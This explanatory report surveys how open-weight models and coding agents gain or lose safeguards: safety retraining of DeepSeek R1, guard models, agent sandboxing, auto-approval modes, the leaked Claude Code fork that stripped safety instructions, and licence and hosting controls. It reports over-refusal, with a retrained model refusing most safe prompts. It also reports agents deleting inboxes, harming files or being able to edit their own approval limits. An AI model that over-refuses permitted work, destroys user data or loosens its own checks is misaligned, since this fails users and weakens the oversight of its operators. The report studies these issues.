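Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, noticed that R1 often recognised a risk in its reasoning and then complied anyway. When a user asked how to hold a large event without alerting the police, for instance, it considered the ethics and then recommended encrypted messaging. The researchers, from three Chinese universities and the company RealAI, decided to train models on R1's own reasoning:

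1. They collected prompts with clearly unacceptable aims, including jailbreaks.
2. They gave these to R1 with an instruction to look for risks as it reasoned and to refuse plainly if it found an obvious one.
3. They threw out every response that did not contain an explicit refusal, which left 15,000 examples.
4. They trained distilled models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on the examples. They did not retrain the full R1.

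The researchers expected this to damage the models' reasoning less than training on short refusals in a different style. Their tests included XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts, many of which look dangerous at first glance, and 200 unsafe ones.

| Test | 7B model before | 7B after | 32B model before | 32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts fully refused (XSTest) | 35.5% | 98.0% | 26.5% | 81.0% |
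| Safe prompts fully refused (XSTest) | 8.4% | 88.8% | 4.8% | 18.8% |
| Harm score under one type of jailbreak (0 is best, 1 is worst) | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 62.2% | 59.1% | 73.6% | 70.1% |

The larger model became much better at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones, as the gap between its refusal rates for the two grew from about 22 percentage points to 62. The 7B model became worse at this. Its gap shrank from 27 points to 9, and it refused nearly everything in the test, including 88.8% of the safe prompts. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues describe the increase in refusals of safe prompts as "slight", which is hard to reconcile with that figure. One of the retrained models refused to answer "How do I best execute a risky plan?"

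They also conclude that safety training did not reduce the models' general ability. The 32B model's average over five tests rose slightly, from 69.7 to 70.3, but only because it did much better on a test of truthfulness. On the other four, which cover mathematics, science and coding, its average fell only slightly, by about one point.

Excessive refusal seems avoidable. The researchers suspect it arose because their training data contained no harmless requests. *COSMO-RL* (2025) used a different method on the 70-billion-parameter distilled model. The share of harmful responses on HarmBench, a standard test, fell from 21.8% to 0.5%, while the model's score on XSTest's safe prompts rose slightly to 98.0%. Size may explain part of the difference, since larger models in the R1 family tend to refuse less.

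Added safeguards can also be too weak. *SafeChain*, an earlier American project, produced an 8B model that refused only 0.4% of XSTest's safe prompts in Zhang, Zeng and colleagues' tests. But it refused just 25.0% of the unsafe prompts, almost the same as the 24.5% for the model it came from. RealSafe's 8B model refused 35.6% of the safe prompts and 87.0% of the unsafe ones.

Adding refusals does not take much data, and can take about as little as removing them. *STAR-1* (2025) used about 1,000 examples and reports an average improvement of 40% in safety with a 1.1% loss in reasoning.

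### Political censorship and harmful requests

R1 also avoided questions that the Chinese government considers sensitive, or gave official answers to them. In February 2025, the AI search company Perplexity released R1-1776, the first well-known version to change this. Perplexity wanted R1 for its own products, and eWeek quotes the company as saying it could not use the model "without first mitigating its bias and censorship". According to There's AI For That's *R1 1776*, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and retrained R1 using about 40,000 user prompts.

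Microsoft then tried to both remove R1's censorship and strengthen its other refusals. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* describes training the full R1 on about 350,000 multilingual examples covering topics where people had reported bias, and on 110,000 examples of safe behaviour and refusals from Tulu 3, a public dataset.

In September 2025, Huawei and Zhejiang University released DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which avoids politically sensitive topics more reliably than the original DeepSeek-R1. Chinese regulators require public AI models to reflect "socialist values". The developers' *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架* explains that they wrote Chinese and English training material based on laws and "core values", with examples of safe reasoning as well as safe answers. They used it first for supervised training and then for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better responses.

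| Version of R1 | Refusals on Chinese politics | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| R1-1776 (Perplexity) | Removed | No additions announced |
| MAI-DS-R1 (Microsoft) | Removed | Strengthened |
| RealSafe-R1 (universities and RealAI) | Not a specific target | Strengthened |
| DeepSeek-R1-Safe (Huawei and Zhejiang University) | Strengthened | Strengthened |

Unlike abliteration, then, retraining can remove political refusals and keep the others.

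Perplexity and Microsoft disagree about how well R1-1776 performs. Perplexity's *R1 1776* reports that the model performed on par with the original R1 in mathematics and reasoning, but Microsoft found that it did much worse than the original on a Chinese-language mathematics test. Microsoft also found that R1-1776 and its own model, MAI-DS-R1, each answered 99.3% of 3,300 prompts on blocked topics, though it rated MAI-DS-R1's answers as more relevant. On 320 HarmBench queries, Microsoft reports that MAI-DS-R1 produced less harmful content than either R1-1776 or the original R1. This does not show that Perplexity made R1 more dangerous, since MAI-DS-R1 could beat both even if they were equally safe.

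Huawei, which co-developed DeepSeek-R1-Safe, gave its test results in a company statement that Reuters reported in The Standard's *China's Huawei co-develops DeepSeek model, improves censoring*. Huawei said the model was "nearly 100 percent successful" at blocking common problems, but only 40% successful when users disguised their requests, for example with role-play or code. Its overall score was 83%, 8 to 15 points higher than rivals including the original R1, so the original must have scored roughly 68–75%. Huawei put the loss of ability at under 1%. According to Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Rules*, that figure is based on tests of knowledge, mathematical reasoning and writing about counterfactuals.

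Huawei's 83% can't be compared with Microsoft's scores because Huawei counts political discussion as a harm, along with toxic speech and incitement to crime. A model that only got better at avoiding politics would score higher on Huawei's test and lower on Microsoft's. Microsoft warns that its version's answers about Chinese governance could conflict with local laws.

The telecoms company China Unicom had already used the name DeepSeek-R1-Safe for a separate model in March 2025. Zhang, Lei and colleagues at the company retrained the full R1 and all six distilled models on about 50,000 examples. On a Chinese safety test, the rate at which the models declined risky questions rose by 18.4%, and the rate of harmful answers fell by 1.5%. The fall was small partly because the distilled models rarely gave answers that the test classed as harmful before retraining. The models had more trouble with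 questions about discrimination, and distillation had made all six distilled models worse at recognising it.

All these developers chose the tests for their own models, and most stood to gain from a good result. The large improvements on plain harmful requests are believable because several teams found them independently. The claims about political answers and relevance depend much more on each company's judgement.

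### Few people download the safer versions

Hugging Face shows a model's downloads over the previous month. R1-1776 had 57,030 in November 2025, while MAI-DS-R1 had 284 in October 2025 and 526 in August 2026. The two models are the same size and need the same hardware, so cost does not explain the roughly 200-fold difference. R1-1776 came out first and got more publicity. It may also have offered a change that users noticed, whereas few people look for a model that refuses more of their requests. Automated downloads could account for part of the gap.

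RealSafe-R1 also has a small audience. RealAI's *RealSafe-R1-8B* had 23 monthly downloads soon after its release in April 2025, and *RealSafe-R1-7B* had 349 in August 2026. One safety-stripped counterpart, huihui-ai's *DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B abliterated*, had fewer than the 7B model, with 180 in May 2026.

But many people get safety-stripped models from Ollama instead. Ollama's *huihui_ai* page lists 672,800 downloads of the abliterated R1 family since its release, less than 1% of the 78.2 million that Ollama's *deepseek-r1* page lists for the original. Most R1 users apparently left its safeguards as they were.

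Microsoft does not seem to have developed its version further. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1-FP8* states that the company is not collecting more data to update the model. According to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1*, a listing on a service that connects developers to hosted models, no provider has offered the model there since December 12, 2025. Anyone who wants the same changes in a newer DeepSeek model has to retrain that newer model.

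### Guard models

A guard model avoids this problem because it is separate from the model it protects. It labels the user's request as safe or unsafe, often with a category such as violence or fraud. If the guard labels the request safe, the main model answers, and the guard checks the answer before the user sees it. A developer can replace the main model and keep the guard, or update the guard without retraining anything else.

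Meta's Llama Guard, first released in 2023, is one of the best-known models for checking whether text is safe. *SafeChain* compared four tools for judging the safety of reasoning models' output and found that Llama Guard performed robustly. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard with open weights. Llama Guard comes with a standard list of hazards, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard uses reasoning to judge whether text breaks a policy the developer has written. A games forum could therefore use it to enforce a ban on discussing cheating without training a new model. But OpenAI acknowledged that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can be more accurate, and that its own model may be too slow and expensive to check everything on a large platform.

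DeepSeek's risk control system works on a similar principle. The company says it raises R1's safety from moderate to superior, which suggests that an outside check can achieve as much as retraining. Developers can also use both, and Microsoft recommends content filters and monitoring even with MAI-DS-R1.

A guard can help a company protect its customers or its reputation, but like any other filter around a downloaded model, it does not stop someone who wants to misuse the model.

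### OpenClaw and the projects that contain it

OpenClaw is a personal agent that people instruct through ordinary chat apps. It can read files, run commands and use the user's accounts. The developer Peter Steinberger started it in late 2025, and it spread very quickly in early 2026. By default it runs directly on the user's computer, but users can set some sessions to run in isolation.

TechTarget reported that OpenClaw's access to the whole machine, persistent memory and ability to communicate with the outside world created major risks, including malware. Torsten Volk, an analyst at TechTarget's sister company Omdia, attributed these risks to OpenClaw's origins as a proof of concept by one person "who never intended it to go viral". Daily.dev's *OpenClaw, but in containers* recounts an incident in which an agent deleted a user's inbox.

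Gavriel Cohen, a software engineer, responded by building NanoClaw in a weekend with Claude Code. It is a new program, not a fork of OpenClaw. Cohen wrapped Anthropic's agent software in about 4,000 lines of his own code, compared with around 400,000 lines in OpenClaw. VentureBeat's *NanoClaw solves one of OpenClaw's biggest security issues* explains that each agent runs in its own Linux container, a closed-off environment that normally contains only the files its operator puts there. If an agent malfunctions or an attacker takes it over, the damage should stay inside the container.

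NanoClaw's small size is a kind of safeguard because a person can review the code. At an illustrative 500 lines an hour, reading its 4,000 lines would take a day, while reading OpenClaw would take 20 working weeks. But the 4,000 lines don't include Anthropic's closed software, which NanoClaw relies on for much of what it does.

In March 2026 Cohen's project partnered with Docker, a company that makes container software, to run NanoClaw in small virtual machines, which separate the agent from the host computer more strongly than containers do. Docker advertised that agents "no longer require constant approval prompts", so the product adds one safeguard and reduces the need for another. Having fewer prompts is reasonable for commands that could only damage files inside the sandbox, which most people soon tire of approving. It is less reasonable for actions that affect anything outside the sandbox,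 since an agent with access to a user's email account can delete the inbox from inside a sandbox just as easily as from outside it.

NVIDIA took a third approach with NemoClaw, which it also announced in March 2026. NemoClaw is a wrapper that installs OpenClaw inside a restricted environment called OpenShell. Rules control which files and internet addresses the agent can reach. If the agent tries to contact an unlisted address, OpenShell blocks the connection and prompts a person to approve or reject it. Unlike plain isolation, this lets a person decide whether data can go to an unlisted address. The protection still depends on the list, because an agent with permission to use an email service can send private files through that service.

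NanoClaw shares no code with OpenClaw, so its developers have no OpenClaw fixes to merge, but they have to keep up with changes to Anthropic's software and terms. NVIDIA gets OpenClaw's improvements without rewriting them, but it also inherits OpenClaw's flaws and has to check that each new version still works inside the wrapper.

NanoClaw found users quickly. About a month after the launch, Docker, which was promoting a partnership with the project, reported that it had over 20,000 GitHub stars and 100,000 downloads. OpenClaw had more than 200,000 stars at the time. NanoClaw had unusual help with publicity because Cohen and his brother Lazer, who worked on it with him, run a public relations firm. VentureBeat disclosed that the firm often works with companies the publication covers.

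### Who does the work, and who adopts it

| Who | Examples | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that use or host models | Perplexity, Microsoft | To make R1 acceptable in their own products or to their customers |
| Security and infrastructure companies | Enkrypt AI, RealAI, Docker, NVIDIA | To sell or promote related products |
| Companies and universities under Chinese rules | Huawei, Zhejiang University, China Unicom | To meet legal requirements on content |
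| Academics | *SafeChain*, *STAR-1* | To publish methods that others can use |
| Independent developers | Gavriel Cohen | To have a safer tool for themselves, and later a business |

Some of these reasons are inferred from what the organisations sell or must comply with, and several organisations probably had more than one. Hobbyists, by contrast, make many of the safety-stripped models, often because they want to use one themselves. They have less reason to add refusals, which mostly protect other people, so organisations with customers, regulators or research budgets do that work instead. With agents, however, isolation protects the person who installs it, which may be why NanoClaw attracted volunteers and users much faster than RealSafe-R1.

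No state directly built any of these versions, but Chinese regulation gave Huawei and its partner a strong reason to build theirs and determined what they counted as safe.

DeepSeek does not appear to have adopted any of the retrained versions. It had no apparent involvement in Huawei's project and did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. It could easily have used RealSafe's method, since the training examples came from R1 itself, but its paper presents the separate risk control system as the way to make the model safer. That system protects people who use DeepSeek's own service, but leaves those who download the weights to find a safer version or a guard model themselves.

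## What do forks of coding agents remove?

Forks of coding agents have mostly removed approval prompts, telemetry and some of the vendor's instructions to the model. Roo Code, a fork of the open-source agent Cline, apparently let users skip approval for file changes and commands before Cline did, but Cline soon added the same option. Forks of Claude Code's leaked source removed its telemetry and some safety instructions, but they could not change the model's training. Vendors were also making approval prompts optional, and in August 2026 Anthropic replaced most of these prompts by default on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

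### Which agent offered auto-approval first?

Cline is an extension for VS Code that edits files, runs commands and can use a browser. It came out in 2024 as Claude Dev, and at first it asked for approval even to read a file. According to Cline's *Change Log*, version 1.4.0 added a setting, off by default, that let the agent read files and view folders without asking. The entry has no date, but the setting came before version 1.7.0, which Claude Dev's release page dates to September 14, 2024.

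Roo Code, originally Roo-Cline, started later, and Ecosyste.ms dates its repository to October 31, 2024. Its developers quickly extended auto-approval to riskier actions, according to its changelog. The table compares the two agents. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect an agent to outside tools.

| What the agent can do without approval | Cline | Roo Code |
|---|---|---|
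| Read files | Version 1.4.0, by mid-September 2024 | Inherited from Cline |
| Change files and run commands | Version 3.0.0 | Version 2.1.2 |
| Use MCP tools | Version 3.2.0 | Version 2.2.2 |
| Run any command | A later "Approve All Commands" button | Version 3.3.22 |
| Everything | "YOLO mode", which users must turn on | Default in the command-line version from February 2026 |

Cline was therefore first with reading, and Roo was probably first with changing files and running commands. Roo had its setting before it added features from Cline 2.2.0, and the next version in Cline's changelog is 3.0.0. The projects numbered their versions separately, so their version numbers alone don't show which came first.

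Cline took at least one of these features from the fork. Its changelog credits Matt Rubens, who led Roo Code, for the option to auto-approve individual MCP tools. Roo Code also copied from Cline, which it credited for the bar that lets users control auto-approval from the chat window. Cline's changelog doesn't credit anyone for the broader settings in version 3.0.0, and its developers may have added them without any influence from Roo Code.

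*Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of 3,820 active forks, found that more than 90% of the changes in a typical fork are never proposed to the original project. That figure doesn't count code that the original project's developers copy from a fork themselves, which the permissive licences of Cline and Roo both allow.

### Roo added limits as well

Roo's developers let users auto-approve actions, but within limits. Roo Code's *Auto-Approving Actions* describes lists of commands that the agent may or may not run without asking, and a check for suspicious constructions hidden inside an otherwise permitted command. By default, auto-approval doesn't cover files outside the project folder. In June 2025, Roo Code also stopped auto-approving changes to its own configuration files, which an agent could have used to loosen its limits (Roo Code, 2025).

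According to Cline's documentation, the model itself marks each command as safe or as needing approval, with no fixed list. This flexibility helps because the same program can be harmless or destructive depending on how the agent uses it. But a model that has misunderstood its task, or is following instructions an attacker planted in a file, may also misjudge which commands are safe. A fixed list avoids this problem, although it can't cover every dangerous command.

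YOLO ("you only live once") is a common nickname for approving everything automatically. Cline's version covers commands, file changes anywhere on the computer and the switch from planning to acting. In its announcement, Cline's team warned that the mode "disables all safety checks" and said they had built it mainly for an upcoming command-line version, where users might want the agent to run without supervision.

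Roo went further by changing the default. According to Roo Code's release notes, version 0.0.53 of its command-line tool approves every action unless the user asks to be prompted. Users previously had to turn off approval prompts with an option whose full name included the word "dangerously". The same release made the agent pick the first suggested answer to its own question if the user didn't respond within 60 seconds. Anthropic's short-lived timer in Claude Code came five months later.

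### The fork closed and the original continued

Roo Code had passed 50,000 installations by early 2025, when it dropped "Cline" from its name. It had more than 3 million downloads by April 2026, when Roo Code (2026) announced that it would close on May 15. The team no longer believed that code editors were the future of programming, and moved to a cloud agent called Roomote. It recommended Cline to its users because Cline's developers had "incorporated much of what we built". Cline was still getting new releases in October 2026, as Releasebot's *Cline Release Notes* (2026) shows.

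Amplifying, a site that profiles AI tools, reports that Roo's maintainers also direct users to ZooCode, a community fork that continues the project. People can still install the last official release of Roo, but it no longer gets security fixes, which is a serious drawback in an agent that may run commands without asking.

Kilo Code began in 2025 as a fork of Roo, and its developers added their own YOLO mode. The company counted about 1 million Kilo Code installs in the VS Code marketplace in spring 2026. Neither this figure nor Roo's 3 million measures active users or how many people turned on auto-approval.

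Kilo no longer depended on Roo by the time Roo closed. In April 2026, Kilo's developers released a version rebuilt on another open-source agent, OpenCode. About three weeks later, Kilo reported that it had since brought in 21 OpenCode releases, roughly one a day, which few volunteers could keep up with by hand.

Automatic rebuilding makes this much easier for a small fork. A fork that only changed an open-source agent's approval default could use scripts like VSCodium's, with a person stepping in when a patch failed or a test showed that the agent behaved differently. Kilo has a harder job because it also develops many features of its own.

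### What the forks of Claude Code's leaked source changed

Developers of Claude Code forks could not automatically rebuild them for new releases, because they had the source of only one version. On March 31, 2026, Anthropic shipped a 59.8 MB file that exposed about 512,000 lines of code. *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) traces the leak to a misconfigured packaging rule. *Inside Claude Code* reported that people had forked the code more than 40,000 times by the time Anthropic removed it, though most of those forks were probably unmodified copies.

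The best-known altered version was free-code. A developer known as paoloanzn created its repository less than three hours after the leak became public and advertised it with the words "All telemetry removed, security-prompt guardrails stripped, all experimental features enabled."

Verdent, a company that sells a rival coding agent, examined these claims. It found that free-code:

- deleted or disabled the code that sends usage data and error reports to outside servers
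- turned on 54 of 88 features that Anthropic had built but mostly not released
- let users connect the program to models from several providers
- removed some safety instructions that Claude Code adds to what the model reads

Verdent's list does not include approval prompts. There was little reason to remove them, because Claude Code already had an official option to skip them all.

The telemetry mainly affected privacy. It included a log of users' apparent frustration, which the developer Alex Kim described to Scientific American as a "product health metric" that didn't affect how the model behaved. Claude Code had settings for turning off usage metrics and error reports, so free-code's users mostly gained assurance that the code was gone. Deleting the telemetry did not hide their work from Anthropic if they used Claude, because they still had to send the model their prompts and files.

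The safety instructions matter more, but they were only one layer of protection. Fortune reported that the leak did not expose the model's weights, so the fork could not change Claude's trained refusals. Verdent concludes that free-code did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour. That is likely for requests that Claude would refuse anyway, but less certain for borderline ones, such as help with a security test that could also be an attack, where an extra instruction might change whether Claude helps. Verdent gives no test results for the two versions on such requests.

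A user could also connect free-code to a different model with weaker safeguards. But the leak wasn't necessary for this, since Cline and other open-source agents already worked with many models, including ones that run on the user's own computer.

### Many stars, little development

By April 23, free-code had 8,038 GitHub stars and 1,858 forks, according to Ecosyste.ms. Its last recorded change was on April 1, about 29 hours after it was created. A notice then said that the project was changing owners and that the repository was blocked in the meantime. Anthropic had also sent takedown notices against copies of the leaked code.

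The project attracted thousands of people but showed almost no sign of maintenance. Users who didn't move to a copy that somebody else had updated stayed on version 2.1.88 of Claude Code and missed Anthropic's later security fixes.

A rewrite of Claude Code attracted far more attention than any of the forks. According to Kilo Code's timeline, *Claude Code Source Leak*, the rewrite, claw-code, gained 50,000 stars in about two hours and had 105,000 within days. Its developer had reimplemented the program in another language, partly to avoid copying Anthropic's code. Its popularity suggests that many people were curious about how Claude Code worked or wanted an open version of it, rather than wanting a version without safety instructions.

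Criminals exploited the same curiosity with fake repositories offering the leaked code. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* reports that these appeared within 24 hours, as part of a campaign that was already using AI tools as bait. One repository delivered Vidar, which steals passwords and other data, and GhostSocks, which routes criminals' internet traffic through the victim's computer. Help Net Security's *Claude Code source leak exploited to spread malware* (2026) reports that the repository's link appeared near the top of Google's results for searches about the leak before it was removed.

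*Claude Code Packaging Error Remains a Lure in an Active Campaign* reports that the fake repository had 838 stars and 1,060 forks, and that people had downloaded the latest version of the malware at least 533 times. The repository used the leak's name, not free-code's, but anyone looking for an altered Claude Code in those weeks had to pick an unofficial repository, and popularity was a poor guide to which ones were safe.

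### Vendors stopped asking about every step

When Anthropic previewed "auto mode" on March 24, 2026, a week before the leak, Claude Code still asked for approval by default before changing a file or running a command. In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic called this a safe default that kept people from starting a large task and walking away. Auto mode became generally available on July 10 and the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14. In late October, Anthropic began extending that default to most of its Claude apps. Users can still choose to approve actions themselves.

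In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier blocks actions that look destructive or reach outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Other vendors made similar changes. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compared the source code of coding agents over three months, found that OpenAI's Codex had added an automated approval check of its own. Codex and GitHub's Copilot command-line tool also let users approve a type of action for a whole session or longer, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026).

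Many users had stopped reading the prompts by then, or had turned them off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives these figures:

- Users approved 97% of permission prompts.
- 62% of users had skipped all permission checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.
- 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

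Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, so they were evidently willing to say no when the question seemed worth considering. But *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may come from fatigue or pressure to finish rather than trust.

People seem to supervise an agent differently as they gain experience. The Decoder reported that, in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose with experience. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them had apparently stopped approving actions in advance and instead watched the agent and stepped in when needed, which works only while they are at the computer.

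*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that auto-approval, which lets agents act without asking the user, contributed to 80 of them. Approval prompts that told users too little contributed to 31. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. These numbers don't show how risky auto-approval is compared with manual approval, since nobody knows how many sessions of each kind ended without harm.

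To compare human review with auto mode, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected these commands 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers who had already seen at least 50 prompts rejected about 5%.

The testers had less to lose than real developers because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic had an interest in the result. But the gap is large. Even if real developers caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would catch about 41%, less than half of auto mode's rate. Anthropic's data from real use shows a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This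 is weaker evidence, because people may choose different modes for different kinds of work.

### How much was left for forks to remove?

Most of the approval prompts that forks removed could already be skipped in the official versions, or soon could be. Roo probably let users auto-approve file changes and commands only weeks or months before Cline did. By the time of the leak, Claude Code users could skip approval prompts with an official option, and by the summer a quarter of sessions started that way. The official option almost certainly got far more use than free-code ever did.

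The clearest exception is the safety instructions, which Anthropic evidently wanted Claude Code to keep. But free-code mainly made them easier to remove, since tweakcc already let users edit the program's standing instructions.

Roo's command-line tool is a partial exception because it stopped asking users for approval by default. Anthropic later stopped asking by default too, but its auto mode replaced the user's approval with a classifier. Auto mode also ignores users' own rules that allow almost any command, so it restored a check that some people had removed.

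## Can developers, hosts and laws limit forks that remove safeguards?

Developers, hosting sites and lawmakers can make models without safeguards harder to find and riskier to distribute, but they have rarely got one withdrawn permanently. People often drop licences that forbid harmful uses when they copy and build on a model. Hosting sites mostly ban specific abuses, such as sexual deepfakes, rather than models that have had their refusals removed. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has held up best in tests, though it works better for some dangers than others. Recent laws target sexual deepfakes and missing watermarks, and barely affect people who remove a chatbot's refusals.

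### Licences that forbid harmful uses

An ordinary open-source licence lets people use software for any purpose. A use-restricted licence lets them run, change and share a model only if they avoid a list of harmful uses. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) argued that such terms would let developers make ethical guidelines legally enforceable, as a complement to legislation. The best-known family is OpenRAIL, short for open responsible AI licence, which the research project BigScience first applied to its BLOOM language models. The restrictions apply to people who distribute the model as well as those who use it, according to an article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Gorwa and Veale (2024) note in *Moderating model marketplaces* that users lose their permission if, for example, they try to predict who will commit crimes or create realistic depictions of people without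 disclosing that they are synthetic.

These licences spread quickly at first. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 40,000 software and model repositories, including Stable Diffusion and Llama 2, used them by the end of 2023. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) looked at almost 650,000 licensed models on Hugging Face and found that 12.1% had such terms, while 61.5% had open-source licences.

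Most of the restrictions cover what people do with a model, not how they change it. Someone who removes a model's refusals and then uses it to write a crime novel may not have broken an OpenRAIL licence. Meta's policy for some newer Llama models forbids removing safety measures, but this has had no visible effect. Among the Western safety-stripped models whose origin 10a Labs could identify, 52% came from Llama. Another 17% came from Google's Gemma, although the *Gemma Terms of Use* also prohibit a list of uses and bar anyone from adding terms that conflict with Google's.

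### Do the terms survive copying?

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced 320,065 cases in which one Hugging Face model derived from another. The licence changed in 15% of them, mostly from stricter terms to looser ones. Gemma's licence most often changed to Apache 2.0 or MIT, permissive licences that don't restrict use, even though Google required anyone passing on a derivative to include its agreement. Most derivatives kept their parent's licence, but many of those licences were already permissive, so there was no reason to change them.

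In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) followed popular models into about 136,000 GitHub repositories. When a model had an AI-specific licence, the application using it kept that type of licence in only 0.4% of cases. This figure probably makes violations look more common than they are, because a program that only tells the user's computer to download a model isn't distributing the model itself.

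Developers often seem to drop licence terms through neglect rather than defiance. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) studied permissive licences, which require little more than a copy of the licence and a credit. Even when a model came with a complete notice, only 5.75% of applications preserved it. Application developers gain almost nothing by leaving out a credit, so they would probably forget many use restrictions too, even if they didn't object to them.

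Enforcement is difficult even when the terms survive. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that only 21.2% of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 had an acceptable-use policy. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but neither their licences nor their Hugging Face pages mention it. US courts are generally sceptical of terms that people had no clear notice of. Vendors also have few ways to see how people use a model after downloading it.

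*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that copyright probably doesn't protect model weights, partly because they lack a human author. A vendor might still sue for breach of contract, but that would be harder against someone who got the model from a redistributor and never made an agreement with the vendor.

Google has since dropped its own restrictions, releasing its newest open models under Apache 2.0. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) praises that licence for its "well-understood terms".

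### The objection from free software

The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for people's freedom to run, study and change software, calls responsible AI licences unethical. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes its argument from April 2026. The foundation says that users need the training data and source code to control a model, and these licences require neither. It also says that licensors can use the restrictions to exercise power over users, and that people who are denied a program can't use it for the common good.

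The complaint about missing data and code is fair, but removing the use restrictions wouldn't supply either. The argument about power is stronger, and a case in Gorwa and Veale's study supports it. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that apparently let users make the Chinese leader Xi Jinping sing. Its staff cited the licence of the underlying voice software, which prohibited "religious and political activities". Hugging Face later said that the rights holder had requested the removal, and Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether official pressure was behind it. GitHub had received a similar request from China in 2021, based on Chinese law rather than a licence, and apparently refused to remove the projects worldwide. A use-restricted licence can therefore be used to suppress satire as easily as abuse, depending on who writes it.

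Some lawyers want to give developers more power over released models, because developers cannot currently recall one released by mistake. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft released its WizardLM 2 model under Apache 2.0 and promptly deleted it because nobody had tested it for toxic output. People had already downloaded and reshared it, as they later did with VibeVoice, and Microsoft could not withdraw the permission it had given them. Gagnon and colleagues propose a licence that would let developers require an update, add restrictions or end permission entirely.

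Such a licence would give a model's developer power over every business built on it. Gagnon and colleagues would therefore require developers to act in good faith, treat all users alike and give them time to comply. They acknowledge that the change would be unlikely to reach every downstream licence. People who removed a safeguard on purpose would have the least reason to comply.

### What hosting sites remove

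A hosting site can delete a file without going to court. Gorwa and Veale describe how three sites came to do this, often after a public controversy.

In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained GPT-J on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board and used the result, GPT-4chan, to publish more than 30,000 posts there. He also uploaded it to Hugging Face, which had no content policy for such a model. The company's chief executive first suggested keeping it online with more warnings and without the feature for trying it in a browser. Staff eventually blocked all access, explaining that they had found no way to ensure that people would use it only for research.

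One user objected that "a model is a tool", and a model that produces hate speech could help researchers build systems to detect it. Hugging Face gave up such uses along with the harmful ones. The case also prompted it to write more detailed rules. By August 2023 these prohibited sexual content made without consent, all sexual content involving minors, harassment and content promoting weapons development, among other things. They did not prohibit removing a model's refusals. A later version, which ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* captured in August 2026, requires uploaders to reduce the risk that people will use their models to make child abuse or pro-terror material.

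GitHub's best-known case concerned DeepNude, a program released in 2019 that turned photos of clothed women into fake nudes. Its creator withdrew it after an outcry, but others reverse-engineered it and published copies. GitHub removed some, yet Gorwa and Veale still found several there in late 2023.

GitHub was more cautious about removing tools that had legitimate uses, partly because of an earlier dispute. In 2021 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed code that demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's email software. Security researchers protested that they rely on such examples, and GitHub adopted a narrower policy than it had first drafted.

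GitHub applied the same approach to deepfakes. In *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024), it asked for public comments on a rule against tools for making intimate images without consent, and promised to protect "valuable research". A GitHub employee said in that discussion that general-purpose tools such as Stable Diffusion would not be affected. The current rule, in *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, covers projects that are designed for such images or encourage people to make them, and takes into account how a project is configured and marketed. It may therefore allow a fork that quietly removes a nudity filter, but would prohibit the same code if it were advertised for undressing people.

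Civitai, a site for sharing image models, had almost no moderation when it opened in late 2022. Its staff admitted that they had copied the site's terms from elsewhere and that "none of us are lawyers". In 2023 it banned sexual images of real people but enforced the ban poorly. Some users downloaded models in case the site removed them.

Payment companies had more effect. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced that it would ban models depicting real people. Users then organised to save the models and re-uploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Payment companies' power to force a site to change what it hosts is also a concern for free expression, even when the result is welcome, because nobody elected them to set speech rules.

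### Enforcement on Hugging Face in 2026

According to the European non-profit AI Forensics (2026), Hugging Face hosted over 2.9 million models in July 2026. Its staff cannot examine each one closely, but some clear violations were easy to find. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models for making pornographic images of female celebrities, many with explicit file names.

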